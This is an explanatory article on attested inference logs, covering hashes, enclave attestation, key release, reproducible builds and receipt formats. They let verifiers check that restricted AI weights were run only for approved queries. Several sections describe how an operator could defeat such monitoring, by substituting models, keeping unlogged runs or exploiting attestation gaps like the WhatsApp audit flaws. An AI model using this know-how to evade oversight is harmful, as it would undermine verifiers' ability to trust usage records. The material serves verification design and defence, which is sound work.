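# Attested inference logs: verifying that restricted AI weights were run only for approved queries

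## What must a record show to prove that restricted weights were used only as allowed?

An attested inference log lists the queries that a computer has run through an AI model, and secure hardware signs the list so that an outsider can check it. The log is meant for an organisation that is allowed to run a model only for certain people or purposes, perhaps under a licence or a treaty, and wants to show that it kept to the rule to someone who has no reason to take its word.

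It is hard to verify how restricted weights have been used because they are easy to copy. Training produces a long list of numbers, the model's weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. To use the model, a process called inference, a computer splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Apart from the weights, this takes only a fairly ordinary program and some suitable chips, so anybody who holds the file can copy it and run the copy in another data centre. An inspector can weigh a store of enriched uranium to find out whether some is missing, but copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged, so examining it would not show that a copy had been made.

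Restricted weights are AI model weights that a rule allows their holder to run only for certain purposes, and an approved query is a request that the rule allows. Without evidence, a promise to run the weights only for approved queries is only as trustworthy as whoever makes it.

### Who checks whom

Five parties are involved. The operator owns or runs the hardware and must follow the rule. Much of the research literature calls this party the "prover", a term from cryptography. The verifier is the outside party that wants evidence. The model owner trained the weights or holds the rights to them. The chip vendor makes the processors and, in many designs, puts secret keys inside them. The user sends the queries.

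One body may hold several of these five roles. An AI company that serves its own model from its own data centre is both owner and operator. If it rents machines from a cloud provider, the provider is the operator, and the owner may well be the verifier, since it wants to know that the provider is not running the weights for other purposes. A company that uses a model for its own research is both operator and user, which is awkward because it submits the queries and also keeps the log.

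In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) allow the operator to be a private institution or a government, and the verifier to be a government body or a third party. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design for checks between rival states, assumes the worst case, in which the operator is a government colluding with all of its domestic companies and the verifier is another such bloc that wants to steal the operator's weights and code. The chip vendor probably belongs to one of these blocs, and a vendor colluding with the operator could make its chips sign anything.

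Suppose a restricted model runs on a cluster of 64 GPUs, and only three approved laboratories are allowed to query it. Together they send 10,000 queries a day, so after 30 days the log holds 300,000 entries. The operator gives the log to the verifier and claims that it records every use of the weights.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Nearly every scheme for checking that restricted weights were used only as allowed uses the same three cryptographic tools, none of which can show whether a log entry is true.

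A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, commonly 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and for a secure function nobody knows how to find two files that share a hash. A verifier who has kept only the hash can therefore recognise a file of several terabytes years later. However, a slightly rounded copy of the restricted weights has a different hash and behaves almost identically, so a rule that identifies a model by its hash also needs a clause covering near copies.

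A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. The signature doesn't prove that the message is true, so an operator who holds the secret key can sign a false record. This is why keys are put inside chips, where the operator is not supposed to be able to reach them, and why attestation has the hardware sign a statement about the software it has loaded.

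A commitment fixes some data without revealing it. A hash of the data alone may not hide it, because if a laboratory's query is one of a thousand stock questions, the verifier can hash all thousand and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to include a long random number in the hash. To commit to a message *m*, the operator picks such a number *r*, computes *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function, and gives the verifier only *c*. The verifier learns nothing useful about *m*, and the operator cannot later claim that the message was different, because it would have to find another pair with the same hash. To open the commitment, the operator reveals *r* and *m*, and the verifier recomputes *c* to check it.

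Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the idea to whole data centres. In their design, devices on the cables hash all traffic that enters or leaves, and only the hashes go to the verifier. The operator must store the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires, because an auditor may request any piece of it. In Cankaya's related design, an operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check outright.

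Once the verifier holds the commitments, the operator cannot change earlier log entries without being detected, but it could have written false entries in the first place.

### Four claims in one

The operator's claim in the invented case has four parts. Identity means that each answer came from the weights named in the log. Accuracy means that running the logged input through those weights gave the logged answer. Approval means that the rule allowed the query. Completeness means that the weights were not used for anything else, on this cluster or anywhere else.

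Let *W* be the restricted weights, *x* and *y* the input and answer in an entry, and *f* the agreed program that runs the model. Identity and accuracy together require that *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*). Approval requires that *x*, with its sender and purpose, belong to the set of allowed queries. A verifier can test all three properties by choosing entries and opening them. Completeness requires that every run of *W* anywhere have an entry, which no number of opened entries can establish.

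Each claim can be false in a different way. For identity, the log may name a model other than the one that was used. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes a cryptographic proof for commercial AI services, lists several substitutions a provider can make secretly: a smaller model at busy times, weights rounded to fewer bits, skipped layers, or a stored answer to a similar earlier request. Each saves money, and at low rates a customer cannot detect any of them from the text alone. With restricted weights, the operator may have a worse motive than saving money. Suppose the invented operator answers 2,000 of each day's 10,000 queries with a small model and logs them as the restricted one. If all queries need about the same compute, this frees nearly a fifth of the cluster, or about a dozen GPUs, to run the restricted weights for someone else, while the number of queries and the GPU hours both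 look right. The operator can also run the restricted weights and log the job under the name of an ordinary model that no rule covers. A verifier who checks only the entries for the restricted model will miss this.

An operator can make the log inaccurate by replacing the question someone asked with a dull one about enzyme stability and a plausible answer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system meant to expose fabricated outputs and substituted models. The provider keeps hashed intermediate values from inside the model for every request, and the client recomputes a chosen block of the calculation and compares the results. Even a perfect check of this sort would not rule out unlogged work. *FlashProve-Next* acknowledges that its own proofs show that the provider has a valid calculation from a given input to a given output, but not which GPU did what. The provider could therefore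 have a valid calculation for all 300,000 entries and still have done any amount of other work.

A query can break the rules even if the operator is honest and the computation is correct. For example, one of the three laboratories might lend its login to a fourth, or an employee of an approved laboratory might ask for something forbidden and label it as routine. How hard this is to check depends on what the rule restricts. If it restricts who may send queries, a signature from the laboratory can settle the matter, as long as the laboratory guards its key. If it restricts content, some person or program has to read the query. If it restricts purpose, the text may not show whether the rule was followed. Cankaya considers the use of a permitted model for a forbidden job the hardest violation to defend against, and argues that a system able to catch it, by rerunning the work to explain the recorded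 traffic, would also catch unlisted models and secret training.

The record must be complete, because a log can omit queries even if every entry in it is true. An operator could log every query from the approved laboratories and run another 500 for an unapproved customer through a second program that keeps no log. Someone could also run a copy of the weights on a rented server in another country. MIRI's *Summary*, a guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to its earlier report on verification, describes monitoring every copy of a deployed model as difficult but possibly doable if developers can keep the weights in a small number of data centres and protect them from theft. On that view, completeness depends partly on how well the owner protected the weights before logging began.

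Baker and colleagues, writing about arms control, arrive at a similar division. Their four subgoals are to verify that models and outputs were produced as the operator declares, that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, that the operator has accounted for all use of its known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. The last two both concern completeness, but it makes sense to separate them because checking known data centres requires instruments on site, while finding hidden ones is closer to intelligence work. Their point about cheating also applies here. An operator that wants to cheat will pick the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the whole regime is about as strong as its weakest part, though they add that a cheat might also spread small violations over several parts. Cankaya and colleagues address only some of these parts. They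 work on capturing evidence about declared computation and about undeclared work in a known cluster, and leave judging compliance and searching for hidden chips to others.

### Who wants such records

The demand for this proof comes mostly from proposals for agreements between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would mainly restrict training, banning runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. But it would let existing AI services continue, so it needs a way to distinguish permitted use from other use. Under Article VII, operators declare what their chips are doing, and a technical body arranges to rerun declared work to check the declarations. If the body cannot get enough assurance, the chips must be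 turned off.

Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. As of August 2025, they were somewhat reassured that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for such work to matter much, but that is less reassuring now. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that AI systems may come to do most AI research, and considers two ways to restrict how models are run. One is an allowlist, under which chips run only models that the authorities have approved. The other is to apply automatic classifiers to all prompts, tool use and outputs. Many companies already scan their own traffic for forbidden uses, so Scher thinks it would be easy to add a category but very hard to prove to outside inspectors that the scanning covers everything. The nearest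 precedent for the allowlist is software meant to stop people copying films and music, which Scher notes has a poor track record.

Cankaya's sample rules for an American–Chinese agreement come closest to the invented case. Governments would have to list an AI system before anyone deployed it, even inside the company that made it. They would also keep a list of forbidden uses, including fraud, covert influence campaigns and help for unlisted users in areas such as biological and nuclear weapons. Under that last item, whether a question is allowed may depend on who sends it.

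These proposals differ on how small an installation they should cover. Baker and colleagues, whose examples include a halt on large-scale deployment of a model while its risks are unmanageable, cover only computation that uses thousands of chips for months, though they acknowledge that deployment may not have to be large to be dangerous. The hypothetical cluster of 64 GPUs would fall far below their threshold but above that of Scher and colleagues, who would forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored facilities (the H100 is Nvidia's data-centre GPU from 2022).

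Few proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on records of individual queries, even now. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Seven call for on-site inspectors, four for verification mechanisms on the chips, three for rerunning declared workloads and two for licensing developers or users. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the uses of a model at inference time among the claims that parties might want to verify, and suggests cryptographic audit trails that are hard to falsify.

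Without a good record, the alternative is expensive. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for states that do not trust each other's monitoring, in which they power the chips down and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, losing everything the chips were earning. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly hopeful that states can avoid this. They judge that states could, within a few years, verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres, given serious effort, new monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks.

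### What the law requires today

As of December 2026, no law or international agreement in force appears to require operators to prove to outsiders what they used a given set of weights for. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist, and a study of how inspections might work (Uppsala University, 2026) treats an AI treaty as hypothetical.

Domestic rules mostly do not address whether weights are run only as allowed. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the main regimes that use computing thresholds, including the EU AI Act and a since-revoked American executive order, and found that all of them attach duties to training and none address inference. American export controls do cover end use, but for chips the check happens mainly before the sale, when the seller compares the customer's declared purpose with its actual business (*Near-Term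 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, objects that state laws make developers report incidents without telling them what evidence to keep. The Illinois act comes closest to regulating the weights themselves. From 1 January 2027, it requires large developers to protect them against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*), but this duty does not limit whom a developer may run them for.

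The closest thing to a logging duty is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. It does not require a hash of the weights or any way to check that the log is complete. It also does not apply yet, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, delayed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the part of the act that contains Article 12, for one large class of systems. For other systems, that part starts to apply in 2028.

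### What sort of operator

How much tampering a record must withstand depends on who might want to falsify it. A careless company does not want to falsify anything, but its log server may crash for an hour, or an engineer may switch the service to a newer version of the model without updating the register. An ordinary log with good signatures would expose most of these faults. But innocent faults look like cheating. As Cankaya observes, a verifier cannot tell from a hash mismatch alone whether the cause was evasion, a memory error or a mistake in the checking software. Unless the parties have agreed in advance how to investigate, the verifier either lets real cheating pass or accuses honest operators until the arrangement collapses.

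A cheating company, by contrast, controls the machines and writes the logging software, so it can produce any of the false records described above. It is still vulnerable because it buys its chips from another company, its employees may talk, and a government can search its offices.

A state can order its companies to cooperate, hire the best attackers, take chips apart in a laboratory and perhaps pressure the vendor. It also wants to stay undetected, which gives the verifier some leverage. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use and found that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement (a second rater rechecked seven and agreed exactly on five), but pessimism about states is common in this literature.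 The UN board's brief, for example, expresses doubt that the confidential-computing features in the most recent chips would withstand attacks by every state.

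## How does an enclave show which model and software are running?

Evidence about restricted weights usually starts from a key inside a processor that the operator cannot access. Such processors can also create an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The operator still powers the computer, loads its software and runs its network, but the operator's administrators cannot read or change the enclave's contents. The industry calls this confidential computing and sells it mostly to customers who do not want a cloud provider to read their data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests also using it for inspection. If customers can check that the software on a distant server keeps their data private, an inspector can use the same method to check that it logs every query.

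### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip at the factory. The chip uses that key to certify other keys, called attestation keys, and signs its reports with them.

When a computer starts, a small program in read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system, and the operating system starts the application. In a measured start-up, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If the register holds *R* and the next component is *s*, the new value is *R′* = *H*(*R*, *H*(*s*)), where *H* is the hash function. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every component and on their order. A malicious program that starts late can add more hashes to the register, but it can't remove its own, because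 it would have to find an input that makes *H* return a chosen value.

The verifier then asks for a report and sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The hardware puts the nonce, the measurement and the version of its own firmware into the report and signs it. Without the nonce, the operator could save a report made while it ran the approved software and send it again after switching to other software.

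The signature alone shows only that some key signed the report. The verifier also needs a chain of certificates in which the vendor, such as Intel or AMD, confirms that the key belongs to one of its chips. The verifier must therefore trust the vendor to be honest and to guard its keys well.

Last, the verifier compares the measurement with a list of reference values. A measurement is a number, so it identifies the software only to someone who knows which software produces it. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chipmaker's deployment guide, the model provider defines the approved software and a separate authority holds the reference values. For restricted weights, the operator should not be able to add to the list alone, because it could then approve a version that keeps no log.

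Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had little memory, so developers had to write software specially for them. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, so ordinary inference software can run inside almost unchanged. Normally the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines, can read all their memory. With Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, the two main systems for confidential virtual machines, the processor encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor never has.

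*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how Intel's version produces a report. When the hypervisor creates a virtual machine, a trusted software component called the TDX module measures the machine's image. When the virtual machine later asks for a report, the processor computes an authentication code over the measurements and a small field that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The untrusted hypervisor carries the result to a separate Intel enclave, which checks the code, which the hypervisor cannot forge, and signs the version that goes to the outside world.

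The verifier can delegate some of the checking. *Remote Attestation*, documentation from the Canadian AI company Cohere for its encrypted inference service, describes two arrangements. On AMD processors, a program on the customer's own computer sends the nonce and checks the evidence, with help from an NVIDIA service for the GPU. On Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes. A verifier from a rival state would probably prefer to check the evidence itself, but it would still depend on the keys that the vendor put in the chips.

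### Bringing the GPUs inside

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory, so a CPU enclave that sent weights to an ordinary GPU would expose them in transit. NVIDIA's H100 and newer Blackwell chips have a confidential mode, in which the GPU switches off debugging features, blocks the host from accessing its memory and encrypts its traffic with the CPU. Each GPU has its own attestation key. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI services, the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and the GPU returns a signed report on its state.

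If the CPU and GPU reports were not linked, an operator could pair a genuine report from a CPU with a genuine report from a GPU that was doing something else. To prevent this, the virtual machine and the GPU usually exchange session keys when they start, so all later traffic between them goes to the GPU that passed the check. The virtual machine then adds the GPU's evidence to its own report. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing many such machines, treats the CPU as the anchor and combines the CPU and GPU evidence into one report for each machine. The verifier first confirms from the CPU's report that the approved software is running, and can then rely on that software's interactions with the GPU.

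This step is easy to leave out. An audit of WhatsApp's AI features at first found no security checks on the GPUs, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

The free field in the CPU's report can also hold a public encryption key, or its hash. The enclave generates the key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. Anyone who checks the report can then encrypt a message with the public key and know that only this enclave can read it, even though the operator relays the traffic.

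In the invented case, the 64 GPUs might sit in eight machines with eight GPUs each. The verifier would collect eight combined reports and check that each contained approved values for one virtual machine and its eight GPUs. But Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start another virtual machine without any monitoring, and the attested ones would not detect it.

### Identifying the weights

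The start-up measurement normally identifies the program that runs the model but not the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, recommends a generic loader that contains no secrets and fetches the weights after it starts. The same loader, with the same measurement, can then run many models. To show which one it is running, the loader has to hash the weights and put the hash into a report. The PAL\*M prototype does this, and its report for a single query covers hashes of the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the question and the answer.

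A badly designed hashing scheme can fail to identify a model even if the hash function is secure. Gloria Z warns about schemes that do not fix the order of the values, perhaps because the designer wants to hide the model's architecture. Suppose a program hashes each layer separately and multiplies the results. The product is the same in any order, so a model with its layers shuffled would have the same hash but behave quite differently. Chantasantitam and colleagues faced the same problem with training data, which programs read in random order. They multiply the hashes of the records, but they attach each record's position to it before hashing, so a reordered dataset gives a different product.

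Another mistake is to hash the weights on disk and then round them to fewer bits. The hash in the report then doesn't match the weights used to answer queries. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) round the model inside an enclave, which then signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the rounded copy.

### Giving the key only to approved software

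Attestation can also stop unapproved software from using the weights. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key in a key service. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave opens a secure channel to the key service and sends its attestation, which contains a new public key. The service checks the attestation against its policy, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and returns the encrypted key. The operator can copy the encrypted weights, but only an enclave with an approved measurement can get the key to decrypt them.

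Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service. A cloud provider's service is the easiest to set up, but anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights, and the provider may be able to as well. A service on the owner's machine avoids this, but the owner must build it securely and check the attestations correctly, both of which are hard. If the service runs inside the enclave, the key never has to leave protected memory, though some current enclaves have no lasting storage for it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise owners to log every use of the key and, for especially risky models, to keep the service offline except when an enclave needs the key.

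The owner has to keep the policy up to date. If the owner finds a flaw in an old version of the software but leaves that version's measurement on the list, an attacker can start the old version, break into it and get the key through the normal release process. An enclave in debug mode is just as dangerous, because outsiders can read its memory.

For the hypothetical cluster, the key service would release the key eight times at the start and again at each restart. After 30 days its log might hold a few dozen entries, compared with 300,000 in the query log, and a ninth machine that decrypted the weights would add an unexplained entry. This is some evidence of completeness, but only if no unencrypted copy exists. Weights from ordinary training exist unencrypted at first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy once the encrypted one is ready, or training inside an enclave so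 that even the owner never has one. Few developers would readily accept either. If the operator also owns the weights, it may have both a readable copy and control of the policy, in which case key release hardly restrains it.

The Weight Custody Manifest is an attempt to put such a policy into a standard form. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published it in September 2026 as a developer preview. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), it is meant for AI developers whose customers want to run valuable models on their own infrastructure. The manifest is a file that names the weights and lists the approved measurements. Both the model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service sign it. To get the key, a machine requests a single-use challenge and returns evidence that binds together the challenge, its measurement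 and a temporary public key. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights key so that only that machine can decrypt it.

The machine must also renew its permission at set intervals, or stop serving and erase the key. That would suit an agreement between states, since a verifier who shared control of the service could end the use of the weights by refusing to renew. But the erasure is hard to prove. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, concedes in the Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that a change of state in a Python program cannot show that memory has been wiped.

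Siddique's article also describes a trial run in which the software released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one that was not on the accepted list. This shows little more than that the decision rule works, because the attestation evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and the run involved neither weights nor an enclave. The public test suite of 91 cases also uses invented certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. That would be a stronger test, but the claim comes from the company that developed the standard.

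### What a measurement can miss

A measurement covers only what the hardware or the start-up code hashes. An attacker may be able to change anything else that affects the program without changing the measurement, and engineers overlook such things even in carefully built systems. One public example is WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarises users' encrypted messages inside enclaves so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, that the security firm found before launch.

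One flaw in WhatsApp's system involved environment variables, short settings that a program reads when it starts. The system loaded them from a file after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider could have used a standard Linux variable to load a malicious library into the enclave, and the attestation would still have passed. The auditors worried about leaked messages, but the same attack would defeat an inference log, because the library could answer some queries without recording them. Meta now restricts the characters that the variables may contain and rejects dangerous variables.

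Another flaw involved the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is present. The measurement did not cover these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have used them to describe a fake device and get the enclave to give it access to protected memory. Meta fixed this by adding a bootloader that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

The client's check of the report had two more problems. It relied on the patch level that the firmware reported for itself, so a compromised old version could have passed as a new one. The client now reads the level from a certificate signed by AMD. The reports also contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have copied its report and connection keys and impersonated it from anywhere, indefinitely. Each report now includes a random number from the client's connection.

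Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits regards the flaws as gaps in implementation, not in the idea of an enclave, and expects other systems to repeat them. That seems fair, but it only partly reassures a verifier. Meta wanted the auditors to succeed, whereas an operator who wanted to run unlogged queries would have good reason to leave such a gap open and not disclose it.

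Even a complete measurement covers only the enclave's state at start-up. An attacker who later takes over the operating system inside the enclave can change programs or settings without changing the measurement. Designers therefore remove features an attacker could use, such as remote login, command shells and tools for installing software. Tinfoil, a company that offers private inference, also includes a hash of its configuration file in the measured start-up command. A small program runs first, enforces the configuration, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the report.

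An approved measurement also does not show that the software is trustworthy, so somebody has to read the code. Siddique's article points out that attestation will confirm that an approved program is running even if the program has a function that copies out the weights. NVIDIA likewise lists malicious software images, vulnerable inference code, a compromised administrator of the key service and physical attacks among the things that its confidential virtual machines do not protect against.

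### Why the build has to be reproducible

Reading the source code helps only if the measured program was built from it. The hardware hashes the binary that the enclave runs, which is compiled from source code and very hard to read. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical cluster publishes source code that logs every query, but builds the real program from a version that skips the log for one customer. If the operator submits the real program's measurement as the reference value, every signature, nonce and certificate will pass verification.

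A reproducible build lets others check that a binary came from the published source code. Anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets exactly the same binary, so one party can publish the program and the others can rebuild it and compare hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that every stage must be reproducible, from compiling the program to packing it into a container (a bundle of a program and its supporting files) and making the final enclave image. Otherwise, if either the model owner or the provider builds the image alone, the other party and the users cannot be sure what is in it.

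Reproducing a build exactly is hard because build tools often insert details that vary from one run to the next. Trail of Bits found that full reproducibility was still a challenge for Meta. The alternatives are to compare source and binary with analysis tools, which takes expert work, or to let a trusted outside service such as GitHub Actions do the build and sign the result. An outside service may be good enough for a commercial customer, but rival states would have to agree on one that neither could influence.

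Commercial providers are becoming more open about their enclave software. Cohere describes its own as open source and reproducibly built. It also publishes signed lists of approved measurements, whose releases appear in a public log, so a special version for one customer would be hard to hide. When Cohere introduced the service in September, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that opening the full serving software was still only planned. The largest AI companies may be less willing to open their inference software because it contains trade secrets, and Gloria Z leaves open whether a verifier can judge such software without seeing all of it.

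### What the prototypes cost

*Attestable Audits*, by a group at Cambridge, is meant to let users check that the model answering them is the one that passed a safety test. The model's developer and an auditor each send encrypted material to an enclave, which runs the test in a sandbox and publishes a signed result with the hashes of the model and the test. When a user later sends a question, another enclave checks that its model has the published hash, then returns the answer with a signed statement linking the model, test result, question and answer.

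Schnabl and colleagues built this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, running the model on four CPU cores without a GPU. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model rounded to four bits per weight, produced 1.84 tokens per second in the enclave, against 202 on a GPU outside one. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU, since a comparable CPU machine without an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens per second. By their price table, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. They report a ratio of 21.7, but that is the ratio for an ordinary CPU, which cost $2.61. If each of the 10,000 daily queries in the invented case needed 500 tokens of output, this model would need 32 such enclaves, whereas one GPU could do the work in about seven hours.

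PAL\*M avoids that penalty because it runs on an Intel confidential virtual machine with one H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues compared it with the same machine without their additional hashing and signing. One question to Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, nearly three times as long. They report this as an overhead of 66% because they divide the extra time by the new total. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227, an overhead of 11% by their measure, compared with 4% and 7% for two other small models.

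The difference arises because hashing took about 27 seconds in the single query and 28 in the whole session, nearly all of it spent on the 15 gigabytes of weights. Producing the signed evidence took less than a second each time. A server that hashes the weights once, as it loads them into protected memory, would not need to hash them again for later queries. At the same speed, a two-terabyte model would take about an hour to hash, which is tolerable if restarts are rare, and sharing the work among several processors would shorten it. Producing fresh hardware evidence for each query would take more time in the long run. At three quarters of a second each, 10,000 queries a day would need about two hours of signing, so it makes more sense to attest a signing key once and let the enclave use it to sign individual records.

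Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, which searches for attacks on a formal description of a protocol, and found that the protocol's guarantees held. The proof assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as described and that nobody attacks it physically. It also treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one unit, so it doesn't cover an operator who swaps the GPU for another.

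Confidential mode now slows GPUs only slightly if engineers set it up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on one machine with the mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they explain the results in enough detail for others to repeat them. A 229-billion-parameter model ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. With unmodified software, a single GPU ran 35 to 39% slower.

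Most of that larger loss occurs because confidential mode makes the software wait for each copy to finish. Normally, the software prepares the next step of text generation while the GPU is still sending back the last token. Each command from the CPU to the GPU also crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulated model that sent about 181 commands for every step, these command delays made generation 2.4 times slower, but only 4% slower when the commands went in one bundle. On a single GPU, moving the copying to a separate thread and bundling the commands brought the loss below 1%. With several GPUs, the remaining slowdown comes mainly from encrypting the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up or attestation, so their figures exclude the time to hash the weights.

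### Services in late 2026, and the largest models

Attested inference is already a commercial product. Gloria Z lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as having systems in production. The current version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which dates from October 2026, describes a service built on AMD's and NVIDIA's confidential hardware. Cohere's encrypted service, introduced in September, attaches an attestation certificate to every response. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding which parts of memory a program reads, also lists Microsoft among the companies building such systems. These systems mainly protect users' data from the provider. An operator could add logging of restricted weights to the same software, but none of these services seems to give an outside inspector evidence that the weights ran only for approved queries.

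Model size is the main technical limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 specialists, describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that the H100's confidential mode did not support several GPUs at once. Blackwell chips, however, encrypt the links between GPUs in one machine, and eight Blackwell B200s have a total of about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at eight bits each.

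Confidential mode becomes difficult to use across several machines. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through the network card, and confidential mode blocks this. The data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU and on to the other GPU, through an encrypted path that Asad and Grunseid measured at about 10 gigabytes per second. They did not test a model spread over several machines. A new industry standard, TDISP, should eventually let GPUs and network cards join the enclave directly, but their test system did not yet support it.

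There is at least one sign that the limit is moving. Phala has offered an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters inside GPU enclaves since 29 July, according to its product page, *Kimi K3* (2026). At four bits per weight, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of a machine with eight B200s, so Phala presumably uses several machines, newer chips or fewer bits per weight. The page offers signed evidence for customers to check but gives no speed figures.

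If the restricted model fits in one machine, each of the invented cluster's eight machines can run a full copy and attest separately, and each would answer about 1,250 queries a day. If the model is larger, the operator must either accept slow traffic between machines, round the weights further and have the verifier approve the new hash, or turn confidential mode off.

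## How is each query recorded so that the record cannot be changed later?

An attestation describes an enclave at one moment, usually when it starts. The approved software may then run for weeks and answer thousands of queries that the attestation does not cover. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a proposal from the American research organisation MITRE, aims to attest software while it runs, which MITRE considers largely undefined so far. For restricted weights, it may be enough for the enclave to sign a receipt for every query and for the log to link the receipts so that a later change to any of them can be detected.

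### The fields of a receipt

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for such receipts. Borys Tsyrulnikov works at Cyntrisec, which develops software for confidential AI, and submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, so this is one company's proposal and not an IETF standard. The latest version, from July 2026, expires on 6 January 2027.

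Each receipt covers one query to one model. Apart from a label for the format itself, it has these fields:

| Field | What the enclave's software writes | What a verifier can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of the model's files, optionally with the hashing method | The known hash of the restricted weights |
| Request hash and response hash | One hash of the query, one of the answer | The original text, if the verifier can get it |
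| Attestation hash | Hash of the hardware's signed attestation | The attestation itself |
| Enclave measurements | A copy of the measurements | The same attestation |
| Nonce (optional) | A random number that the requester sent | Only the requester's own record of the number |
| Receipt number | A random 16-byte identifier | Earlier receipts, to find duplicates |
| Time | The enclave's clock reading when the answer was ready | Nothing |
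| Sequence number | A count of receipts since the software started | Nothing |
| Issuer, model name, model version, policy version | Text that the operator chooses | At most a list of expected names |
| Running time, peak memory, security mode | The software's description of its own run | Nothing |

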